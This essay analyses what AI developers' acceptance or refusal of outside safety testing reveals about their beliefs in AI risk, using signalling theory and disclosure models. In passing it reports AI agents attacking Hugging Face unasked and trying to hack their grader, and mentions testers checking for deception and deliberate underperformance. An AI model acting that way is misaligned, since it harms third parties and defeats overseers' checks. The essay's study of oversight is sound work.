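# What accepting or refusing outside AI testing shows about beliefs in AI risk

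## Outside testing of AI models and how beliefs are inferred from it

In external testing, people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models or safety practices. Testers of the most capable ("frontier") models mostly look for dangerous capabilities. They check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or plan a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people who supervise it. External testing is voluntary in the United States, so developers decide whether to allow it, who does it, and on what terms. Governments make a related choice when they decide whether to let other governments inspect their systems or see what they know.

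People infer that a company takes the danger of AI seriously if it gives an unreleased model to a government laboratory for testing, and that it doesn't if it declines. Both inferences may be wrong. Judging them requires knowing what the company handed over and how much an observer can learn about a belief from such an act.

### What outside testers do and what they receive

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes three forms of outside work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to the model. Such teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking, among other things. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's own experiments and recommend changes. In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their own field. One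 panel worked through biological scenarios it had devised and scored how much the model's answers would help a novice.

What outside testers can find depends on their access to the model, the information they have about it and the time they are given, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. At the low end, outsiders can test the model only after release, through the same public interface that customers use. The product's safeguards stay on, so testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few answers for sound statistics. Testers also can't discover a danger until the public already has the model.

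Pre-deployment access, the use of a model before its release, removes that last defect, but it can still be limited. With "black-box" access, the tester sends queries and reads the output, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access gives the tester all of the internals and the ability to retrain the model.

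Access to a model without its safeguards is separate from access to its internals. Developers can build a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one, and a tester with only black-box access can use it to measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safety mitigations. It let several other groups read the model's reasoning, where a tester may catch a model underperforming on purpose.

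Then there are records and people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. Their argument is that harm can come from a model that never leaves the building, or from poor information security, and that nobody will discover a bad decision procedure by querying a model. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the peak of current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the top could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. (An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a developer for a period with some of the access its employees have, would go some way in this direction.)

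Assessments vary as much in length as in depth. Some run for more than 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues note that the UK government's testers and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each increase in access brings the developer more risk or work. A tester with next-word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. One who serves several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff have to supervise the testing, and a long test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can contain most of these problems with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Still, companies that accept outside testing may take on very different burdens, since one may allow five days of black-box queries while another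 opens its training records.

### How governments came to test models

Governments took on a formal role in outside testing at the AI safety summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leaders from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and several other firms. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders carry it out. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies alone to judge the safety of their models. The statement placed no legal duty on any company. The UK launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), alongside the statement.

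The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these established a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

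The Trump administration kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the new name as a turn away from regulation that used national security as a pretext. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the work stayed largely the same, and CAISI went on testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

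On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluation before release, assessment after it, and joint research. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That total combines evaluations before and after release, so it does not show how often developers gave early access. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to stop a release.

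NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's AI plan. Tom's Hardware identified these as the OpenAI and Anthropic deals and concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part. The five do not include Meta or Amazon, whose cloud business attended the Bletchley summit.

A second channel followed within a month, when President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The agencies choose the models by their cyber capabilities. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research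 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

CAISI's position meanwhile weakened. The Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website within a week, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By autumn the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A November Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and said it had no permanent leader.

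### From an act to a belief

A revealed belief is a belief that an observer attributes to someone because it best explains what that person does, whatever the person says. The best explanation can be hard to identify from the action alone, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. For example, a landlord who calls in a gas engineer may have smelled gas, may be sure that the boiler is sound and want a certificate to show to tenants, or may be legally required to have a yearly check.

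Probability theory has an exact rule for how far an act should move an observer. Write the observer's opinion as odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the observer learns of the act and the posterior odds those after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

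Let the hypothesis be that a company's leaders think their new model could do serious harm, and start at even odds. Suppose first that nearly every company accepts testing, 98% of those whose leaders are worried and 94% of the rest. Then suppose that the test is so burdensome that only 30% and 5% accept. (The figures are invented.)

- Common act: 1 × (0.98 / 0.94) ≈ 1.04, so the probability rises from 50% to 51%.
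- Rare act: 1 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 6, so the probability rises from 50% to 86%.

An observer can infer little about someone's beliefs from an act that nearly everyone performs. Even an act that looks serious or expensive is little evidence of worry about AI risk if people without that worry would have done it too.

In the same invented example, 98% of worried companies and 94% of unworried ones accept testing, so 2% and 6% refuse. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the probability that a company is worried from 50% to 25%. Refusal can therefore be informative even when acceptance is not. But the result depends on a ratio of two small numbers, and with about five leading developers in the country, nobody can estimate either from experience. If a few worried companies refused because they feared leaks, the inference would weaken or reverse. Likelihoods in this field are judgments,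 so it is worth trying several values when applying the rule.

The hypothesis being false also covers a lot of ground. It includes every other reason for saying yes, and the more good reasons an unworried company has, the closer the ratio comes to one. (Weighing several motives against each other needs more than a two-way comparison, and it needs evidence on what companies do after bad results.)

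Game theorists add that the developer knows it has an audience. The standard model is the signalling game, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out formally. One player, the sender, has a randomly assigned "type" *t*, which only the sender knows, and chooses a message *m*. The receiver sees the message, forms a belief *p(t | m)*, the probability of each type given that message, and acts on it. Here the type is what the developer believes, the message is acceptance or refusal, and the receivers are legislators, customers and the public. The paper also describes a modified game in which the sender may move again after the receiver has acted. This version fits testing fairly well, since the developer still decides about release after the testers report.

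Types pool when they all send the same message. The likelihood ratio is then one, so *p(t | m)* equals the prior *p(t)* and the observer learns nothing about the type. Types separate when each sends a different message, so the message reveals the type. Most real cases fall between the two.

Whether the types separate depends on cost. Suppose that acceptance earns a company a benefit *b* in public trust, and that it costs a worried company *c₁* on balance and an unworried one *c₂*. Only the worried accept if *c₁ < b < c₂*. If *b* is larger than both costs, everyone accepts and the types pool. A costly signal is an act that would cost too much for anyone who lacked the trait in question. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how states might reassure each other about powerful AI, gives the example of a country that mobilises troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive,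 so other countries can infer something about resolve from it. The study also shows that such signals fail when the prize is large enough, because an aggressive state will bear the same cost as a peaceful one and wait for an opportunity to act.

This gives some reason to doubt that accepting outside testing shows an AI company is worried about risk. Leaked know-how, staff time and delayed releases cost a worried company about as much as an unworried one, so *c₁* and *c₂* are close together, with little room for *b* between them. The expected cost of a bad result is higher for a company that thinks its model is dangerous, which could lead confident companies to accept testing and worried ones to refuse. However, a worried company also gains more from learning early what is wrong. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

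### Which belief, and whose

Even a high likelihood ratio supports only the hypothesis that went into it, and "the company believes AI is dangerous" runs several hypotheses together.

Beliefs about a particular model can be confused with beliefs about AI in general. The 2024 memoranda covered major new models to come, so signing them could at most express a view about where the technology was heading, not about any one of those models. A developer might think its present model harmless and sign because of what it expects in three years. Once a standing agreement exists, handing over the next model is routine, so it has a likelihood ratio near one and provides little evidence of the developer's beliefs. The kind of danger also matters, since a company may worry greatly about cyberattacks, which CAISI tests for, and give no thought to models that escape control, or the other way round.

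A second confusion is between how likely harm is and whether testers can do anything about it. A company that cares only about reducing harm has reason to accept a test when

*p × r × L > c*

where *p* is the probability of harm without the test, *r* the share of that probability the test would remove, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of the test. A company with *p* at 10% and *r* at 1% gets the same answer as a company with *p* at 1% and *r* at 10%. In both cases the test removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk. The first company is ten times as worried, and an observer who sees only the decision can't tell them apart. Low values of *r* are not far-fetched, given that some testers get black-box access and less than a week.

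Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain them into something dangerous. It asked outsiders to review this experiment rather than run it themselves, and gave as its reason that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. The effort OpenAI put into a worst-case experiment fits that reason better than it fits indifference to the risk, which someone who saw only that independent tests were missing might have inferred.

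It can also be unclear whose belief a decision about testing reflects, because companies don't have beliefs in the way that people do. A chief executive who thinks the danger is remote may sign a testing agreement because the safety staff would otherwise resign, or because the board is nervous about lawsuits. The agreement is then evidence about the staff or the board, and shows only that the executive took them seriously. It makes sense to ask whose choice made the difference, though outsiders seldom know. The problem is worse for governments. Transformer describes the American decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI had a marginal role.

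Leaders also leave office or change their minds, whereas the usual proofs about costly signals assume that a sender's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They also raise the power shift problem, which is that an actor's conduct under today's constraints may be a poor guide to its conduct once it has far more power. Both problems apply to developers. An agreement from August 2024 is evidence about the people who made it, at a time when models were weaker and less money was at stake. By 2026 it is weaker evidence about whoever runs the company.

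### Four readings of the same act

In June 2026 OpenAI went beyond voluntary access and called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both real safety concern and business interest, because mandatory review favours large companies with money to spare. It also questioned how voluntary the existing cooperation was, since the government had already shown in its conflict with Anthropic that it would apply pressure.

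Those remarks touch on most of the explanations an observer has to weigh. A developer may accept outside testing because it thinks its models may be dangerous and wants help finding out. It may be confident of passing. It may want to protect its reputation, since a show of openness wins trust and may keep stricter rules away. Or governments, customers, rivals or the law may leave it so little choice that its decision reflects those pressures more than its own beliefs. Similarly, a developer may refuse because it sees little danger, expects to fail, fears the publicity, or has a duty to keep its model secret. Several of these explanations can apply to one company at once.

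## The view that accepting tests shows concern about the risk

Some people take a developer's acceptance of outside testing as a sign of worry because testing has disadvantages for the developer. It delays the release and shows outsiders information that a rival would pay for. If the testers find that the model can help someone attack a hospital network, customers, legislators and the press may learn of it. A developer that thought the danger was small would gain at best confirmation of what it already believed, so it would refuse the tests. On this view, the natural explanation for accepting them is that the developer thinks the testers may find something and wants to know.

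### Amodei's case for outside evaluators

The fullest statement from a developer is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this process might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

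Amodei's first remedy is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the offer included a desk, a badge, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

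Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes another passage, where he wrote that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

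The argument is that accepting outside tests helps verify a company's stated worries about AI risk, which are easy to express. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the chief executives of other major AI companies had signed the same statement about extreme risks that he had. A signature therefore did little to distinguish one company from another. He added that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators, and doing so might distinguish a company more clearly. Amodei states his worries outright and doesn't ask readers to infer them from the testing, but by November 2026 he was close to drawing that inference himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered Anthropic's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles" and said that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

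### When a cost carries information

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained when an act that takes money or effort can inform people who observe it. In his example, employers who can't observe an applicant's ability look at the applicant's education instead. If able people find study easier, there may be a level of education that only they think is worth the effort. An employer can then infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Spence's later description of such a signal as an activity whose cost "varies with product quality, independent of the buyer's response".

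The act therefore has to cost the wrong type more, and here the wrong type is the developer that sees little danger. Let *K* be the cost of delay and exposed secrets, *q* the developer's own estimate of the chance of a damaging finding, and *h* the harm that such a finding would do to the company. As before, *b* is the gain in public trust, *p* the probability of harm, *r* the share of it that the test removes and *L* the size of the loss. Accepting is then worth

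*b + (p × r × L) − K − (q × h)*

Both developers have about the same *b* and *K*, but the worried one has a higher *p* and *q*. Spence's condition therefore holds only if the difference in *p × r × L* is larger than the difference in *q × h*.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, *b* is 25, *h* is 50 and *L* is 2,000. The worried developer puts *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%, while the unworried one puts them at 0.5% and 5%. A burdensome test costs 40 and a cheap one 15. Helpful testers remove 20% of the risk and unhelpful ones 2%.

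| Test | Worried developer | Unworried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Burdensome, helpful testers | +10, accepts | −15.5, refuses |
| Cheap, helpful testers | +35, accepts | +9.5, accepts |
| Burdensome, unhelpful testers | −26, refuses | −17.3, refuses |
| Cheap, unhelpful testers | −1, refuses | +7.7, accepts |

Accepting a test shows that a developer is worried about AI risk only when the test is burdensome and the testers are helpful. When the test imposes little burden and the testers are unhelpful, the usual inference is backwards, because only an unworried developer accepts. The popular argument relies mostly on delay and lost secrets. These can lead an unworried developer to refuse, but a worried developer accepts only if it expects the testers to make its model safer.

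### Four ways of paying

Political scientists long recognised two kinds of costly signal between states, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does next. The sender bears sunk costs at once and can't recover them. With tied hands, it bears a cost later, and only if it goes back on its word. Instalment costs also come later, but the sender bears them whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs come at once, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis spends money, but the shelters would make a war less harmful to it, so its threat to fight is easier to believe.

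*Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in test facilities (sunk costs), sustained verification (instalment costs) and work on models whose reasoning people can interpret (reducible costs). CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender has already incurred sunk costs whether or not it backs down.

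Quek notes that most real signals mix several mechanisms. Pre-deployment access involves all four.

The sunk costs of accepting a test are the staff hours spent on preparation, the work of building a version without safeguards, and the days the release is delayed. There is little evidence on what a delay costs. When the White House held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a few weeks in 2026, the AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, called the delay "annoying but not an epic deal". Sriram Krishnan, the president's departing AI adviser, thought that holding models back for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Neither gave a figure. A test that takes less than a week may not delay the release if it runs while the company prepares the launch, so these costs are probably small for most voluntary testing.

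A public promise to admit testers is easy to make but carries a penalty if broken, so it constrains the developer, though perhaps loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge within days. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* judged that the pilot OpenAI began in November fell short of that pledge, and OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different, later commitment. If the main penalty for scaling back a promise is criticism from people who follow the field closely, most companies can bear it. Test results can constrain a developer more. Once testers have published a finding that a model is dangerous, a developer that releases it unchanged could damage its reputation or be sued. Those consequences may be serious, but they arise only where testers are free to publish.

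Standing agreements and embedded evaluators bring instalment costs, because they take up staff time for as long as they last. They also bring a continuing risk of leaks from outsiders who have learned a company's methods, which is similar to the continuing danger of an accident that Quek counts among the instalment costs of a nuclear base. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But Quek also separates instalments that a sender can't escape from those it can stop, and a company can end a voluntary testing agreement, so observers have to give its future costs less weight.

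A developer can recover some of what it spends on building test versions and preparing staff to work with outsiders, but only if it acts on the findings, which may help it avoid a recall or a serious accident. This part of the expense comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, since the return depends on how seriously the developer takes the results. Still, an unworried company can recover some of it too, because customers also pay for a model with fewer faults.

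Quek tested how people judge the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The signal's past or future cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. Only reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what an audience believes, which can be wrong, and a threat of war between two invented countries is very different from a testing agreement. If the results apply to AI testing, small sunk costs and loose promises shouldn't do much to persuade the public, and developers would do better to show what they changed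 after a test.

### Faking, context and drift

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines whether an act keeps the meaning that people give it. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how conventions spread and decay in a population, to analyze how AI companies show that their work benefits society, for example by agreeing to independent audits.

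Signals differ in how easy they are to fake. A gazelle that leaps high at the sight of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle can't do it. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, and harmless frogs can have the same colours. Rosenstock argues that cost and difficulty of faking are two ways of looking at the same thing, since either can keep the wrong type from sending the signal. An announcement that outsiders have tested a model is more like the frog's colours, because any developer can arrange a brief test and announce it. Months of access to training records are more like the leap. (The leap shows fitness, though, and deep access may likewise show that a company has little to hide, which isn't the same as being worried.)

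Vague terms make faking easier. Rosenstock points out that a seller can cheat more safely with a "bushel" than with a kilogram, because buyers tolerate small changes in what the word covers. "External testing" is similarly vague. It can mean five days of queries or a team working in the company's offices, so a company can give testers less access each year and keep using the term.

Accepting tests can also mean different things at different times and to different audiences. Anthropic submitted models to outsiders in mid-2023, before the Bletchley summit and before either government had a testing institute. An observer could learn more from that than from the same act in 2026, when all five of the leading American developers had agreements with CAISI. A recruit may see embedded evaluators as a sign of the company's values, while an investor may see them as a mark of quality. Rosenstock adds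 that the people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere even if outsiders can learn nothing from the document about what the company will do. Amodei's essays could be honest and still be poor evidence of how Anthropic will behave when safety becomes expensive.

Finally, a signal such as accepting tests changes meaning once somebody rewards it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The standard story is that British colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Amodei's November essay describes a similar reward for responsible conduct. He asked recruits who had joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies became much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the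 Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

Amodei wants rivals to copy the practice of having outside evaluators, whatever their motives. But if recruits and customers reward companies for having evaluators, companies that see no danger will have them too. As more companies copy the practice, having evaluators becomes weaker evidence of what a company believes, even if the evaluators make AI safer.

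### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows.

1. Letting outsiders test an unreleased model costs a developer a good deal.
2. A developer that thought the danger small would not pay that cost.
3. A developer that thought the danger serious would pay it.
4. This developer let outsiders in.
5. So it probably thinks the danger serious.

Much testing places little burden on a developer. An unworried developer may allow a week of black-box queries because it takes little staff time and pleases the government. Defenders of the view can reply that they mean only the more demanding forms, such as embedded evaluators who may publish, or testing that could stop a release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Amodei called for compulsory third-party tests in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated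 AI research), with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. A company that could lose a product to such an agency would be accepting a serious burden. However, asking for a law places little burden on a company until a legislature passes one, and the law would burden its rivals equally. Accepting the same burden alone would be much better evidence of concern.

Even when testing is very burdensome, a developer that isn't worried about the risk may accept it for reasons other than safety. It may want customers' trust, or it may fear that observers will take a refusal as an admission (called unravelling). According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei publicly answered a critic who questioned Anthropic's motives by listing choices that had hurt the company, including a delay to its Mythos model and a clash with the US Department of War. He granted that people could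 suggest ulterior motives for each. Zvi agreed that the harm to the company was substantial but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company's choice.

A long list of sacrifices looks like stronger evidence than a single one, because a sceptic needs an ulterior motive for each. The list adds less if one motive could explain every item. A wish to be known as the careful company, for example, would explain a delayed release, a quarrel with a ministry and a team of evaluators.

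A developer that worries about AI risk might still refuse outside testing for fear of leaks. It has the usual commercial secrets to protect, and if it thinks its model could help attackers, the theft of the model or the methods behind it is one of the dangers. It might reasonably decide that keeping everyone out is safer. But a developer can often restrict what testers see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admitted outside evaluators but, fearing leaks, withheld its models' architecture from them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while technical controls kept Google's assets hidden from the testers. The pilot left some things unverified and still required some trust in Google.

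Fear of leaks also weakens the argument less than it seems to, because acceptance is still decent evidence of worry even if some worried developers refuse for that reason. In the earlier example, 30% of worried developers and 5% of unworried ones accept a burdensome test. If fear of theft leads half of those worried developers to refuse instead, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3. An observer who started at even odds would then be 75% confident that a developer who accepts is worried, instead of 86%.

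A worried developer may also doubt that testers can help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thought evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. AI companies also told NPR that the science falls well short. This objection applies less to embedded evaluators, who can check whether a safeguard is running without predicting what the model will do.

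A test that helps only a little may also be worth accepting if the possible loss is huge. Suppose the loss is $200 billion, a low reading of the damage that Amodei feared from a botnet. A test that cuts a 1% risk of that loss by a hundredth is then worth $20 million. But most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. Leaders who count only their own company's losses would value the test far less, however convinced they were of the danger. So we can rely on a worried developer to accept testing only if it also cares about harm to others.

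Infobae raised a different objection to Anthropic's pledge, that letting others watch isn't slowing down. Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, but the step Anthropic took alone left its own pace unchanged. His defenders can answer that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals while removing little of the total risk, whereas evaluators can start to reduce the risk at one company immediately. That is a sound reason for a worried company to begin with evaluators, but an unworried company that wanted to keep its lead would make the same choice. If it also expected the evaluators to find little wrong, it would have even less to lose by letting them in.

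## The view that accepting tests shows confidence of passing

A developer that expects outside testers to find little wrong has an obvious reason to let them in. A used-car owner who invites a buyer to bring a mechanic probably thinks the engine is sound, and the invitation reassures the buyer even before the mechanic inspects the car. On this view, accepting tests is evidence that a developer thinks its model is safe, and refusing them is close to admitting that it isn't.

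A company that fears where AI is heading may still be confident that its latest model will pass. But for the model being tested, this reading conflicts with the previous one, that acceptance shows concern, because a concerned developer thinks testers may well find a problem and a confident one thinks they won't.

### Why silence counts as bad news

The argument comes from economics. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a seller without competitors would tell customers about a product if it could keep quiet but couldn't lie. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Customers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller whose box held three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. A box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven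 would have said so. Customers therefore assume the worst quality that a label allows, and the seller does best by stating the exact number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to report everything. Unlike Spence's student, neither seller has to do anything burdensome to be believed, because the evidence is enough to persuade the buyer.

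To apply the argument to AI testing, suppose that each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (very safe), and that all scores are equally likely. An outside test is free and reveals the score exactly. Observers base their trust in a tested developer on its model's score, and their trust in an untested developer on the average score of all untested models. Every developer wants as much trust as it can get.

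If developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no developer accepts the test, outsiders will assume each one has the average score, 50. A developer that would score 80 does better by accepting, as does every other developer above 50. Once they accept, the average among those that refuse falls to 25, which gives developers between 25 and 50 a reason to accept as well.

| Trust that silence earns | Developers that gain by accepting | Average score of those still silent |
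|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | above 25 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | above 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | above 6.25 | 3.125 |

Two more rounds bring the average below 1. This process is called unravelling. Real developers and observers can skip the rounds because they can see that the process won't stop above zero. Let *T* be the score below which developers stay silent. Observers then assign silent developers a score of *T*/2. A developer exactly at *T* must be indifferent between silence and the test, so *T* = *T*/2, and the only solution is zero. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith applies the same argument to students deciding whether to show their grades, and proves that full disclosure is the only stable outcome.

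If unravelling ran to its end, all but the very worst developers would accept testing, so an observer would learn almost nothing from a developer's acceptance. The observer would learn from the test results instead, and a refusal would be strong evidence that the developer was among the very worst.

### A test that costs something

Now let the test cost a developer the equivalent of 15 points of trust, in staff time, delay and exposed secrets. A developer accepts only if its score minus 15 is more than silence earns. At first only those above 65 accept. The average of the rest is 32.5, which brings in developers above 47.5, and then those above 38.75. The process stops at 30, because

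*T* − 15 = *T*/2, so *T* = 30.

Developers below 30 stay silent, and observers value them at 15, the average of the scores from 0 to 30. A developer at 40 would keep 25 points after paying for the test, so it accepts. One at 20 would keep only 5, so it stays silent. A developer at 29 knows that it is much better than observers think, but it would gain less from proving this than the test costs.

The cost also determines how much each decision tells observers, who started with an estimate of 50.

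| Cost of the test | Developers that accept | Average score of those that accept | Average score of those that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | above 30 | 65 | 15 |
| 40 | above 80 | 90 | 40 |

Refusing a test is a very bad sign about a model if the test imposes no burden, but only a mildly bad one if the burden is heavy. A company that turns down a week of black-box queries therefore looks more suspicious than one that turns down embedded evaluators. Once the burden reaches 50, no company accepts, so observers learn nothing from a refusal.

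As in the argument for concern, accepting a test is more informative when the test is more burdensome. But on this view, a developer accepts a burdensome test because its model is so good that proving it is worth the burden, not because it fears what the model might do. An observer who knows only that the test was burdensome can't tell which explanation is true.

Smith also points out that testing shifts trust from bad developers to good ones without changing the average, so whatever developers spend on tests is a loss to them as a group. In the example, 70% of them lose 15 points each by being tested, an average loss of 10.5. Before they knew their own scores, all of them would have preferred an agreement that nobody would be tested. Such an agreement would hurt the public, which could no longer tell safe models from dangerous ones. But if a whole industry resisted testing, that would be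 poor evidence that its members thought their own models were dangerous.

### Developers with nothing to show, and trusting observers

Observers may not know whether a silent developer has any evidence to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts even when it would be of no use to a rival. Smith explains that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) calls this the "benefit of doubt".

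Suppose that a quarter of developers have no evidence about their models, and make the test free again for the rest. The cut-off is now 33.3. Out of 100 developers, 25 are silent because they have nothing to show, and their average score is 50. Another 25 are silent because they know their score is below 33.3, and their average is 16.7. The combined average is 33.3, which is what a developer at the cut-off would get by accepting. Since the two groups are the same size, an observer should put the chance that a silent developer is hiding a low score at one half. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller of a poor product says nothing, and the buyer can't distinguish that from an inconclusive test.

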